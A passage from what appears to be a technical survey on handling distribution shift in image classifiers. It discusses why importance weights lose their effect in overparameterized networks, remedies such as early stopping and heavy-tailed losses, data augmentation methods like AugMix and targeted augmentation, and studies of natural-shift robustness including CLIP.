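By contrast, a model with one parameter that uses only the third number of each input cannot fit both labels, because that number is 1 in both inputs and the model must give them the same prediction. Its best single prediction is the weighted average of the labels, which is 0.9 with the first pair of weights and 0.1 with the second. Here the weights determine the result, as they did for the straight line fitted to a curve in the previous section.

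This case also shows how removing an image differs from giving it a tiny weight. If the second example has a weight of one in a million, the model still ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), though training takes far longer. If the second example is removed, the model ends at (1/2, 0, 1/2) and predicts 0.5 for the removed input.

The theorem allows a separate positive weight for each example, so it covers covariate shift as well as label shift. Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training but approach positive limits, and to very wide neural networks. As the layers get wider, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks to zero. The proof relies on such networks behaving almost like linear models during training. Ordinary networks often don't, so the theorem helps explain the experiments on them but doesn't guarantee the same result.

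### Why the effect fades slowly

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters keep growing. For linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, the boundary then approaches the maximum-margin one, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weights do not change this boundary, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not move the nearest points.

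In a classifier with one input, x, the effect of the weights fades as training continues. The training data are a positive example with weight 64 at x = 1 and a negative one with weight 1 at x = −1. The classifier's score is θx − c, so its boundary is at x = c/θ. When the classifier is confident, the cross-entropy of an example is about e^(−m), where m is the margin, the score in favour of the correct label. Multiplying this loss by 64 is equivalent to subtracting ln 64, or about 4.2, from the margin. The two weighted losses balance when c is about −2.1, so c settles near that value while θ keeps growing. The boundary is at about −0.21 when θ is 10 and −0.10 when θ is 20, and it approaches zero, where it would be without weights.

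In this model, θ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the boundary takes a long time to settle. Byrd and Lipton saw a similar delay in deep networks, where the effect of the weights faded long after training accuracy had reached 100%. When they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while engineers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Weights can therefore still matter in a short training run, even when the theory predicts that their effect would eventually disappear.

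### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this period by training a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and common from rare classes by step 150, but could not tell the two rare classes apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70.

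Their explanation uses a simplified model with squared loss, in which the features of each training image are free parameters. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the matrix of training labels. If common classes have R times as many images as rare ones, the distinction between common classes is √R times as strong as the one between rare classes. At R = 10, learning to separate the rare classes takes 3.2 times as long as learning to separate the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size nearly remove the delay, leaving a gap of about 13% between the fastest and slowest distinctions. But the weighted and unweighted models converge to the same solution.

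The analysis covers only class weights and training images, so it does not show when to stop training for the best accuracy on target images. One practical solution is to hold out some source images and use the weighted accuracy on them to decide when to stop. Weights still work here because the network has not been fitted to the held-out images. Wang and colleagues chose their stopping points this way, and early stopping improved the accuracy of weighted networks on both of their image datasets.

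### Strong regularization

An L2 penalty can prevent the exact fit. In the two-point example, the loss becomes half the weighted squared error plus ½μ‖θ‖². With μ = 0.01, the predictions are 0.99 and 0.03 when the first example has most of the weight, and 0.94 and 0.00 when the second does, so the weights matter a little. With μ = 1, the predictions are 0.63 and 0.28 in the first case, and 0.14 and 0.03 in the second. The weights matter a great deal, but neither model fits the training data well.

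Zhai and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks with squared loss, regularization can preserve the effect of the weights only if it keeps the training loss from approaching zero. If the training loss of the regularized, weighted network falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of a network trained without weights or regularization by at most an amount proportional to √ε. They illustrated the result with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a regularization penalty of 0.1, weighted and unweighted training led to the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the parameters differed, but the training loss no longer went to zero.

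Regularization also makes the weights hard to interpret. The ratio q(x)/p(x) specifies how much each image should count, but the actual effect also depends on the penalty μ. Byrd and Lipton asked how an engineer should choose the penalty to get the intended correction, but had no answer.

### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies with cross-entropy, not with large networks. Their alternative is a loss that falls more slowly once an example has a comfortable margin. It behaves like an ordinary loss below a margin of β, and above that it is

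ℓ(m) = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α

For a linear model on separable data, gradient descent then approaches the direction that minimizes Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α among all correct classifiers of the same length. This sum includes the weights, so they still affect the boundary however long training continues. In the example with weights of 64 and 1, setting α to 1 makes the final margins differ by a factor of 4, the cube root of 64. The boundary ends at −0.6, whereas cross-entropy would have returned it to zero.

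In a simplified label-shift problem where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, Wang and colleagues prove that the new loss works well if the rare class has a weight of about τ³. The cube root also helps to explain why this weight is larger than the textbook weight of τ. With ten times as many cats as dogs, each dog would count about a thousand times as much as a cat. In the same problem, they prove that the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% if the imbalance is severe enough.

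They tested the loss on two sets of photographs, training each network past the point where it fit every training image. The first task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten cats for every dog in training and equal numbers in the test. The second was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits from CelebA. The four groups of portraits, defined by hair colour and sex, each had between 33 and 1,446 training images but equal numbers of test images. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy on either set. They consistently helped with the new loss, and raising the textbook weights to the power 1.5 for the animals and squaring them for the portraits helped more. The weighted new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points.

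Early stopping narrowed the gap. The new loss was still significantly better on cats and dogs, but the two losses were closer on the portraits. Cross-entropy was also competitive when the training set was cut down to equal group sizes, which fits the earlier finding that removing images works where reweighting them does not. On cats and dogs, another method, which adjusts the network's outputs for each class, scored 2 points higher than the new loss after extensive tuning. It had reached only 58.6% with its published settings, about 10 points lower, so tuning changed its score by much more than the difference between the two methods.

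None of these tests used weights estimated from unlabelled target images. Wang and colleagues knew the class or group sizes, but an engineer facing covariate shift would have to estimate w(x). Raising noisy estimates to a higher power would magnify their errors and further reduce the effective sample size.

### Re-estimating the weights during training

The algorithm by Fang and colleagues, described in the previous section, first trains the network for a few epochs without weights. It then computes new weights for each small batch of training images by kernel mean matching and treats them as constants in the update, so the network cannot lower its loss by changing them.

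Fang and colleagues' method (2020) addresses the problem of poor features but does not by itself solve the problem of the exact fit. Zhai and colleagues' theorem covers changing weights if they approach positive limits. Kernel mean matching can set an image's weight to exactly zero, which removes the image from that update. If an image keeps getting zero weight, the network no longer has to fit it, and the theorem does not apply. This may be part of why the method works, though the paper's mathematical argument is about how to estimate the weights, not why they lose their effect. In experiments on three standard datasets with two kinds of shift, Fang and colleagues found that the method compared favourably with the best methods of the time.

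### Reweighting on WILDS

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), also changes weights as it goes. It divides the training data into groups, such as hospitals, and tries to minimize the loss on whichever group is doing worst. At each step it multiplies the weight of group k by

exp(ν × loss on group k)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If ν is 0.1 and two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, the worse group's weight rises by about 10.5% relative to the other's. Once a network fits all its training images, every loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment with six digits, the group weights did settle, and the model ended with the same parameters as ordinary training.

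Reweighting and worst-group training also failed to improve on ERM in most tests on real shifts, according to Zhai and colleagues, who cite the WILDS benchmark and another large comparison from 2021. Early stopping did not improve results significantly either, although it had helped on some easier tasks.

The weights' loss of effect is probably only part of the explanation. In the Camelyon17 task, for example, the test hospital supplied no training images, so even weights that kept their full effect might not have helped. These comparisons also used much smaller networks than the pretrained models most engineers now start from.

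### Training only a small final layer

Engineers often train only the last layer of a pretrained network. This layer may be too small to fit every example, in which case the importance weights again influence which examples it fits. It helps to train the layer on images that the network has not seen, because the network's features may already separate its own training images perfectly.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out which weights are best in this situation. They studied two classes and tried to minimize the error on whichever class does worse. The usual advice is to weight the rare class by π₋/π₊, the ratio of the common class's share to the rare one's. For squared loss and features that follow a bell curve within each class, they found that the best weight is larger:

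ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ / (2π₊ − δ)

Here δ is the number of features divided by the number of training images. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five images per feature, ρ is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7, compared with the usual 4. With many more images, the extra term disappears. If δ is greater than 2π₊ (0.4 in this example), no weight can equalize the two error rates.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the last layer of a 34-layer network on held-out images. In CelebA, 21% of the portraits were labeled "straight hair", and three directions accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's features, so they used 3 as the number of features. With 20 images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight reduced the worst-class error considerably. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost the same, and neither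 was the best in practice. The results show that weights can work on a small last layer, but again these were class weights.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, used weights that depend on the image. They learned features from labelled source images, trained a domain classifier on those features to estimate the weights, and then fitted a three-layer network to the fixed features using the weighted loss. They tested the method on Office-Caltech, which has 2,533 pictures in ten classes from four sources, including Amazon and a webcam. Accuracy was 68.9% with weights computed from the features, 67.2% with weights computed from the original images and 66.7% without weights. They caution that the differences between the four sources may not be pure covariate shift.

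Pretraining raised accuracy by much more than the 2.3 points gained by weighting. With the Amazon pictures as the target and the other three sources as training data, ordinary training reached 59.2% accuracy from a random start and 95.8% from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With the Caltech pictures as the target, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 87.5%. From the same pretrained start, Jiao and colleagues' full method scored 85.9% and 76.9% on these two targets, and it was less accurate than ordinary training on three of the four targets. The weights may not be the cause, because the method also trains its features with a different objective.

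## Data augmentation

Data augmentation makes new training images by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating, recolouring or blurring existing ones while keeping their labels. It can also add fog to clear pictures when the training set has no foggy ones. Importance weighting cannot supply foggy images, because it only changes how much each existing image counts.

### Training on a wider distribution

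Let a(x′|x) be the probability that the random alterations turn image x into image x′. Training on altered images then amounts to drawing them from a new distribution,

p_aug(x′, y) = Σ p(x, y) a(x′|x), summed over x,

in which every altered image inherits the label of its original. The rest of training stays the same, except that the network usually gets a fresh alteration of each picture in every epoch.

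Data augmentation corrects a covariate shift if two conditions hold. The altered images must cover the target distribution, so p_aug(x′) must be positive, and not vanishingly small, wherever q(x′) is positive. The labels must also remain correct, so p_aug(y|x′) must equal q(y|x′).

Adding fog to some of the training images can bring a foggy target inside the support of the augmented training distribution, p_aug. Matching the target's proportion of foggy images matters less than it does for reweighting, because a network flexible enough to handle both clear and foggy streets can learn both from a mix with too little fog. An engineer can also increase the proportion by applying fog more often.

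The second condition is easy to violate. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows how changing the colours in a picture of one kind of bird can turn it into a picture of another. Suppose two equally common species differ only in colour, one red and the other yellow. If the program swaps the colour in 10% of the pictures, a tenth of the birds that look yellow in training carry the wrong label, and the best possible model assigns a probability of only 90% to the species it predicts. If the program swaps the colour in half of the pictures, colour carries no information about the species, and the model can do no better than chance. A program that shifts or rotates pictures for an object detector must move the bounding boxes too.

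Importance weights can lose their effect in deep networks, but augmentation avoids this problem because each new image adds another example that the network has to fit. In the previous section's two-point example, the inputs were (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and every choice of importance weights led to the parameters (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). If the third number records something irrelevant, such as the make of camera, an engineer can add a copy of the first input with that number set to 0, which gives (1, 0, 0) with label 1. The only parameters that fit all three points exactly are (1, 0, 0), so the camera no longer affects the prediction.

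### How AugMix works

Applying one simple alteration adds little variety, and networks tend to memorize it. A long chain of alterations adds more variety but can make a picture unrecognizable. AugMix, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, blends several short chains instead:

1. Choose between one and three operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels, and apply them one after another. Do this three times, always starting from the original, to get three altered copies.
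2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and use them to average the copies pixel by pixel. Call the result x_aug.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the original: x_mix = m x + (1 − m) x_aug.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixed image.
5. Run the network on the original and both mixed images, and update it to reduce the loss below.

If a pixel has brightness 100 in the original image and 140, 60 and 90 in the augmented copies, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the copies an average of 106. Blending that average with the original, which has weight m = 0.6, gives a final value of 102.4. This blending keeps most mixed images fairly close to the original.

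Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network gives to the original and the two mixed images, and let M be their average. The loss is

−log p₀(y) + λ × ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the original image. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they diverge. In a two-class problem where the network gives the right class probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50%, their average, M, is 70% and the divergence is 0.068. The mixed images enter the loss only through this consistency term, so the network's predictions on them are never compared directly with a label. The network still learns to treat them like the original, which is a mistake if the alteration has changed the right answer.

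On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a 50-layer network's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, the best result at the time, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The relative error fell by 21 points for contrast and 18 for motion blur, but by only 8 for fog and 7 for brightness.

An experiment on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, measured how much each part of AugMix contributes. Ordinary training had an error of 26.9%. Applying a single random chain to each image cut the error to 17.0%, mixing several chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term cut it to 11.2%. Random variety alone therefore accounts for over half of the improvement. Adding AugMix to another blending method raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing did not always help.

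To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including noise, blur, and changes in contrast and brightness. Later work showed that this was not quite enough to make the test fair.

### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon, and the high frequencies are fine texture and grain. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) used this division to explain why an augmentation can improve accuracy on one corruption and reduce it on another.

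They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way (with flips and crops), one with random Gaussian noise added to every image, and one with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. The table gives the accuracy of each in per cent, averaged over five severities:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | AutoAugment |
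|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Noise augmentation raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered accuracy by 18 points in fog and 25 under contrast changes. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a model that was worse on foggy roads. The mean corruption error, with the ordinary network as the baseline, improved only from 100 to 98, because it is based on ratios of error rates and the error in fog almost tripled, from 10% to 28%. On ImageNet, noise augmentation also raised accuracy under Gaussian noise, from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it in fog, from 57.2% to 47.4%.

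Noise obscures fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on broad patterns. This helps against other corruptions that mostly affect fine detail, including many kinds of blur. But fog and contrast changes mostly alter the broad patterns, which the network now depends on more. To check this, Yin and colleagues added noise to images at only the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network made more than twice as many errors on these images as the ordinary one.

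Matching a corruption's frequencies is not always enough for augmentation to help, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on "fog noise", whose strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. The network's accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training. They suspect this is because natural images contain most of their information in the low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine grain but still needs broad patterns.

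A wide mixture of alterations worked better than any single one. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment and found that this version improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. In another test, they trained a network on all but one of the available corruptions, at a single severity, and tested it on the one left out. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) from 54.3% to 90.2%, and accuracy under contrast changes from 82.3% to 90.2%. Accuracy in fog hardly changed, at 90.6%. Some of the training corruptions were similar to impulse noise, but perhaps none were similar to fog.

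### Similarity between the training changes and the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such resemblances matter. They describe an alteration t by the average change it causes in the features of a trained network,

f(t) = average over images of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ],

where φ(x) is the network's last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average f to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme. It uses the closest alteration and not the average one because a good scheme should produce many different kinds of image, of which only a few need to resemble any particular corruption.

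Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations, the same ones that AugMix uses. The distance between the augmentations and a corruption predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 test corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6, but brightness was an exception. Some resemblances between augmentations and corruptions were not obvious. Several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look much like motion blur, so shifting operations help against it even though none of them blurs anything. AugMix also overlays shifted copies, which may explain part of its large gain on motion blur.

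They then built a harder test of whether the gains carry over. From 30 new corruptions, they selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C and adjusted the severities so that an ordinarily trained network found both sets about equally hard. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others:

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Share of the gain that carried over |
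|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

(DeepAugment distorts an image by altering a network's internal representation of it.)

AugMix and patches of noise performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a second set of unfamiliar corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage and the noise kept almost none. No augmentation helped much with some corruptions, such as "inverse sparkles", where the error was 76.7% with ordinary training and 74.3% with the best augmentation. The new corruptions are probably not just harder in general, because five networks that did not get their robustness mainly from augmentation were not consistently worse on them than on ImageNet-C.

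In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise was close to zero. Adding a few alterations similar to the test corruption helped much more than adding many dissimilar ones hurt. An engineer who doesn't know what the target images will look like can therefore include a small share of each of many alterations. To check whether this has worked, Mintun and colleagues suggest holding out some kinds of corruption for the final test, chosen to be unlike those used in training and tuning.

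All of this concerns synthetic corruptions, and robustness to those only weakly predicts robustness to natural shifts.

### Augmentation aimed at a known difference

Engineers often know something about how the new setting will differ. For example, hospitals stain tissue in slightly different shades, and every wildlife camera has its own background. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies how to use such knowledge.

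"Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations" groups image features by whether they vary between sites and whether they help predict the label at every site. In wildlife camera images, the number of trees behind an animal varies between cameras and has no lasting connection to the species. The habitat also varies, but it helps identify the species at any site, because no wild elephant lives in a Guatemalan forest. A targeted augmentation therefore randomizes the trees and leaves the habitat alone. Flips and crops don't change either feature, and methods that try to remove every difference between sites remove the useful habitat information along with the trees.

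Gao and colleagues analyzed targeted augmentation in a simplified linear setting with unlimited images from each of D training sites and p features that vary between sites. A model that ignores all p features has some avoidable risk at new sites. They proved that ordinary training leaves, on average, at least a fraction 1 − D/p of that risk, which is 80% with 100 sites and 505 such features. Flips and crops don't reduce it, and neither do more images from the same sites, because with few sites the model can identify each one by its irrelevant details and predict what was common there. With targeted augmentation, only the useful site features affect the avoidable risk. Once D is large compared with their number, this risk shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

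For the Camelyon17 tumour images from WILDS, their augmentation randomly varies the colours of the two stains, hematoxylin and eosin, and leaves the shapes of the cells alone. For the iWildCam wildlife pictures, a program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty background from another camera, but only from cameras that have also photographed that species. The table compares these with ordinary training and three general-purpose methods:

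| Training | Camelyon17, new hospital (accuracy, %) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2 | 30.2 |
| RandAugment (random standard operations) | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| MixUp (averages of two images) | 69.4 | 28.9 |
| CutMix (a patch from another image) | 60.9 | 28.4 |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5 | 36.5 |

Varying the stain colours gained 25 points on the tumour images, far more than any reweighting method described so far has gained on a real shift. Blending images sometimes made results worse, perhaps because it distorts the shapes of cells and animals as well as their surroundings.

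In the wildlife experiment, selective pasting scored 36.5, but the score was only 34.7 when the program pasted animals onto backgrounds from all the cameras, including places where the species had never appeared. The second condition explains the difference. If an animal is blurred or half hidden, the right probability for each species depends partly on the habitat, so pasting the animal into the wrong habitat teaches the network a false relation between image and label. On iWildCam, the targeted method also showed effective robustness, meaning that it raised accuracy at new cameras by more than its accuracy at familiar cameras would predict. The general-purpose methods raised accuracy at new cameras only by about the predicted amount.

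The method requires someone to know the relevant difference and be able to simulate it. Stain colour is an unusually easy case, but the wildlife version needs an outline of every animal. Gao and colleagues also chose their settings using images from another hospital and other cameras that appeared in neither training nor the final test, which a team with data from only one site couldn't do.

### Augmentation and pretrained models

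The networks in that table are small, and the Camelyon17 network started from random parameters. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a large CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Without augmentation, it reached 96.0% accuracy at the new hospital and a score of 43.5 on the new wildlife cameras, both well above the small networks' results with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation raised CLIP's results to 97.1% and 45.5. The 1.1-point gain on the tumour images removed more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

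Augmentation is still needed with pretrained models, because they lose accuracy under ordinary blur and frost, as the 2026 measurements described earlier show. Liu and colleagues, who made some of those measurements on CLIP and DINOv2 models, propose further training to reduce the problem. They measure how widely an image's embeddings scatter when it undergoes common edits, for example by the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of them. A radius of zero means that the edits do not change the embedding. Their training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for robustness and one for usefulness in other tasks. The second loss is needed because a model could become perfectly robust by giving every image the same embedding, which would make it useless. In their experiments, the training improved robustness without reducing usefulness.

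*Suppress and Diversify*, an August 2026 paper on corruption robustness, still treats augmentation as a leading approach. It says augmentation consistently improves robustness and cites Yin and colleagues among the evidence. I think that is too generous. Yin and colleagues' results support the claim for average accuracy and for broad mixtures of alterations, but noise augmentation made their networks much less accurate in fog.

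### Simulated fog and night

For driving, the obvious targeted augmentation is bad weather. The usual formula for fog mixes the clear colour J of each pixel with the colour A of the fog:

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, which limits visibility to about 100 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 41% of the contrast with the background, and one 150 metres away keeps about 1%. If the distant pedestrian differed from the background by 50 grey levels in the clear picture, the fog reduces the difference to about half a level, which an 8-bit image can't represent.

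If a program adds fog that hides a pedestrian, whether it should keep the box around that pedestrian depends on how the real foggy pictures are labelled. If annotators mark only the people they can see, keeping the box makes the label inconsistent with the real ones and trains the detector to report people in blank fog.

The formula needs the distance to every pixel, which driving datasets often provide but ordinary photographs don't. In their survey of corruption robustness, Wang and colleagues describe ImageNet-3DCC, a test set that uses each scene's geometry to make fog and blur more realistic than in ImageNet-C.

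In 2018, Christos Sakaridis and colleagues used the formula to add fog to Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. Training on the simulated images raised the mean intersection over union of one segmentation network from about 44% to 46% on 101 real foggy photographs. The gain was small, and the network was an early one by today's standards. Real fog also comes with wet roads, headlights and different traffic, which the formula doesn't add.

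Night is harder to simulate because darkening a daytime picture leaves out the noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a random error of about 100, or 1% of the signal. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and the error is about 10, or 10% of the signal. Dividing the daytime brightness by 100 keeps the error at 1%, which makes the picture dark but unrealistically clean. A program can add the missing noise, but simulating street lamps, headlights and their reflections would require a model of the whole scene.

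### Generated images

Image generators could in principle supply conditions that no formula describes. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written prompt such as "a bus in a snowstorm". But the pictures may differ from real ones in other ways. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from such pictures, found that classifiers were significantly less accurate on images from the generator Stable Diffusion than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A training set of generated pictures can therefore introduce a covariate shift of its own. To narrow the gap, *CNS-Bench* used a generator that had learned a new "word" for each class from the ImageNet images. Training on generated pictures can still help, and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports a benefit from applying style transfer to them.

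Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, designed a diffusion method specifically for covariate shift. They tested it on tables of industrial sensor readings, not on images, but it combines generation with weighting in a way that could interest vision engineers:

1. Divide the training rows into groups with similar operating conditions.
2. Train an encoder that compresses each row to 16 numbers, together with a predictor that uses them. A penalty on the variance of the loss between groups favours features that work equally well in all of them.
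3. Train a diffusion model to generate new sets of 16 numbers. At each step, push the result towards points where the predictor gives the intended label and away from regions that are already crowded.
4. Sort the real and generated rows into clusters, and give more weight to clusters with low losses and few close neighbours.
5. Train the final model on all the rows with these weights.

One of the four datasets contains readings from 16 chemical sensors that aged over 36 months. The final model was trained on the first five batches and tested on the last five. Its accuracy was 64.8% without the weights or the generated rows. The weights alone raised it to 66.2%, the generated rows alone to 68.0%, and both together to 69.1%. An existing diffusion model for tables reached 67.2% with the same weights. On truck data, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.6%. On simulated aircraft engines, the typical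 error fell only from 45.5 to 45.2, a smaller change than the variation between runs.

Ordinary importance weights made the generated data less useful. When Cao and colleagues estimated density ratios from a validation set and used them to weight the sensor data, including the generated rows, accuracy dropped from 68.0% to 62.4%. The validation set came from an earlier period than the test data, so the weights adjusted the training data to match the wrong period.

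The method cannot guarantee that the new rows cover the right regions or have correct labels, which are the two conditions for augmentation. It has no target data to show which regions to cover, and a generated row's label is correct only if the predictor trained on the source data gets it right. The method also requires features that identify the operating conditions, either given or found by clustering. In a table, these can be separate columns, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, but in a photograph, fog occupies the same pixels as the pedestrian.

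## Collecting more varied data, and data from the new setting

Reweighting and augmentation start from images the engineer already has. Collecting new images costs more, but it can add conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as a worn lens or the haze over a particular city. Engineers can collect broadly and hope the images cover the conditions the model will be used in, or they can collect images from the new setting, with or without labels.

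A short calculation gives the least that a broad mixture can guarantee. Suppose a share π of the training distribution has the same images and labels as the target, and the rest comes from elsewhere. The risk on the mixture is

R_p = π R_q + (1 − π) R_rest

Since the loss on the rest of the mixture can't be negative, R_q ≤ R_p / π. If the target makes up a tenth of the mixture and the model is wrong on 2% of new images from the mixture, it is wrong on at most 20% of target images. If the target's share is 0.5%, the same 2% error rate gives a limit of 400%, which is uninformative. Real models often do better than this limit, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

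### Testing 204 models on natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Most earlier work had used synthetic changes, so the study included seven natural shifts, which use unedited photographs and video frames. ImageNet-V2, for example, repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Eighty-six of the classifiers used a method intended to improve robustness, and 30 were trained on far more data than the 1.2 million images of standard ImageNet. The study measured effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

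More diverse training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for a very large network trained on 300 million images collected by Google. On ImageNet-V2, the last network lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend. Another network trained on the same 300 million images scored 0.2 points below the trend, despite having roughly 300 times as much data as a standard model. Taori and colleagues suggest that the quality or diversity of the labels may explain the difference.

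More images of the same kind did not improve effective robustness either. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of its images, smaller subsets gave lower accuracy but the same effective robustness. This fits the theory of Gao and colleagues, in which extra images from the same sites leave the error at new sites unchanged. However, the experiment can't show whether effective robustness would also stay the same with datasets much larger than ImageNet.

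Robustness to synthetic corruptions was a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For robustness to adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. There were exceptions on particular shifts, such as ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The combination of AugMix and DeepAugment gained 11.2 points of effective robustness there, though the best model trained with extra data gained 29.1.

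Networks trained to resist adversarial changes also lost less accuracy than expected when tested a few frames later in a video. But on one of the two video datasets, they were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on the later frames than the ordinary networks they came from. Their effective robustness came mainly from lower accuracy on the easy frames.

### Why CLIP was more robust

OpenAI's CLIP models, released in 2021, lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet classifiers. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images to match each image to its own caption rather than to others. Its robustness could therefore have come from the language, the training loss, the amount of data or the kind of images.

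Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations separately. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, so they could train models on the same images with either captions or class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on the natural shifts. Starting from the language half of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

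Their second experiment took language out of YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned pictures. CLIP is robust when trained on this dataset. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts, while CLIP trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness.

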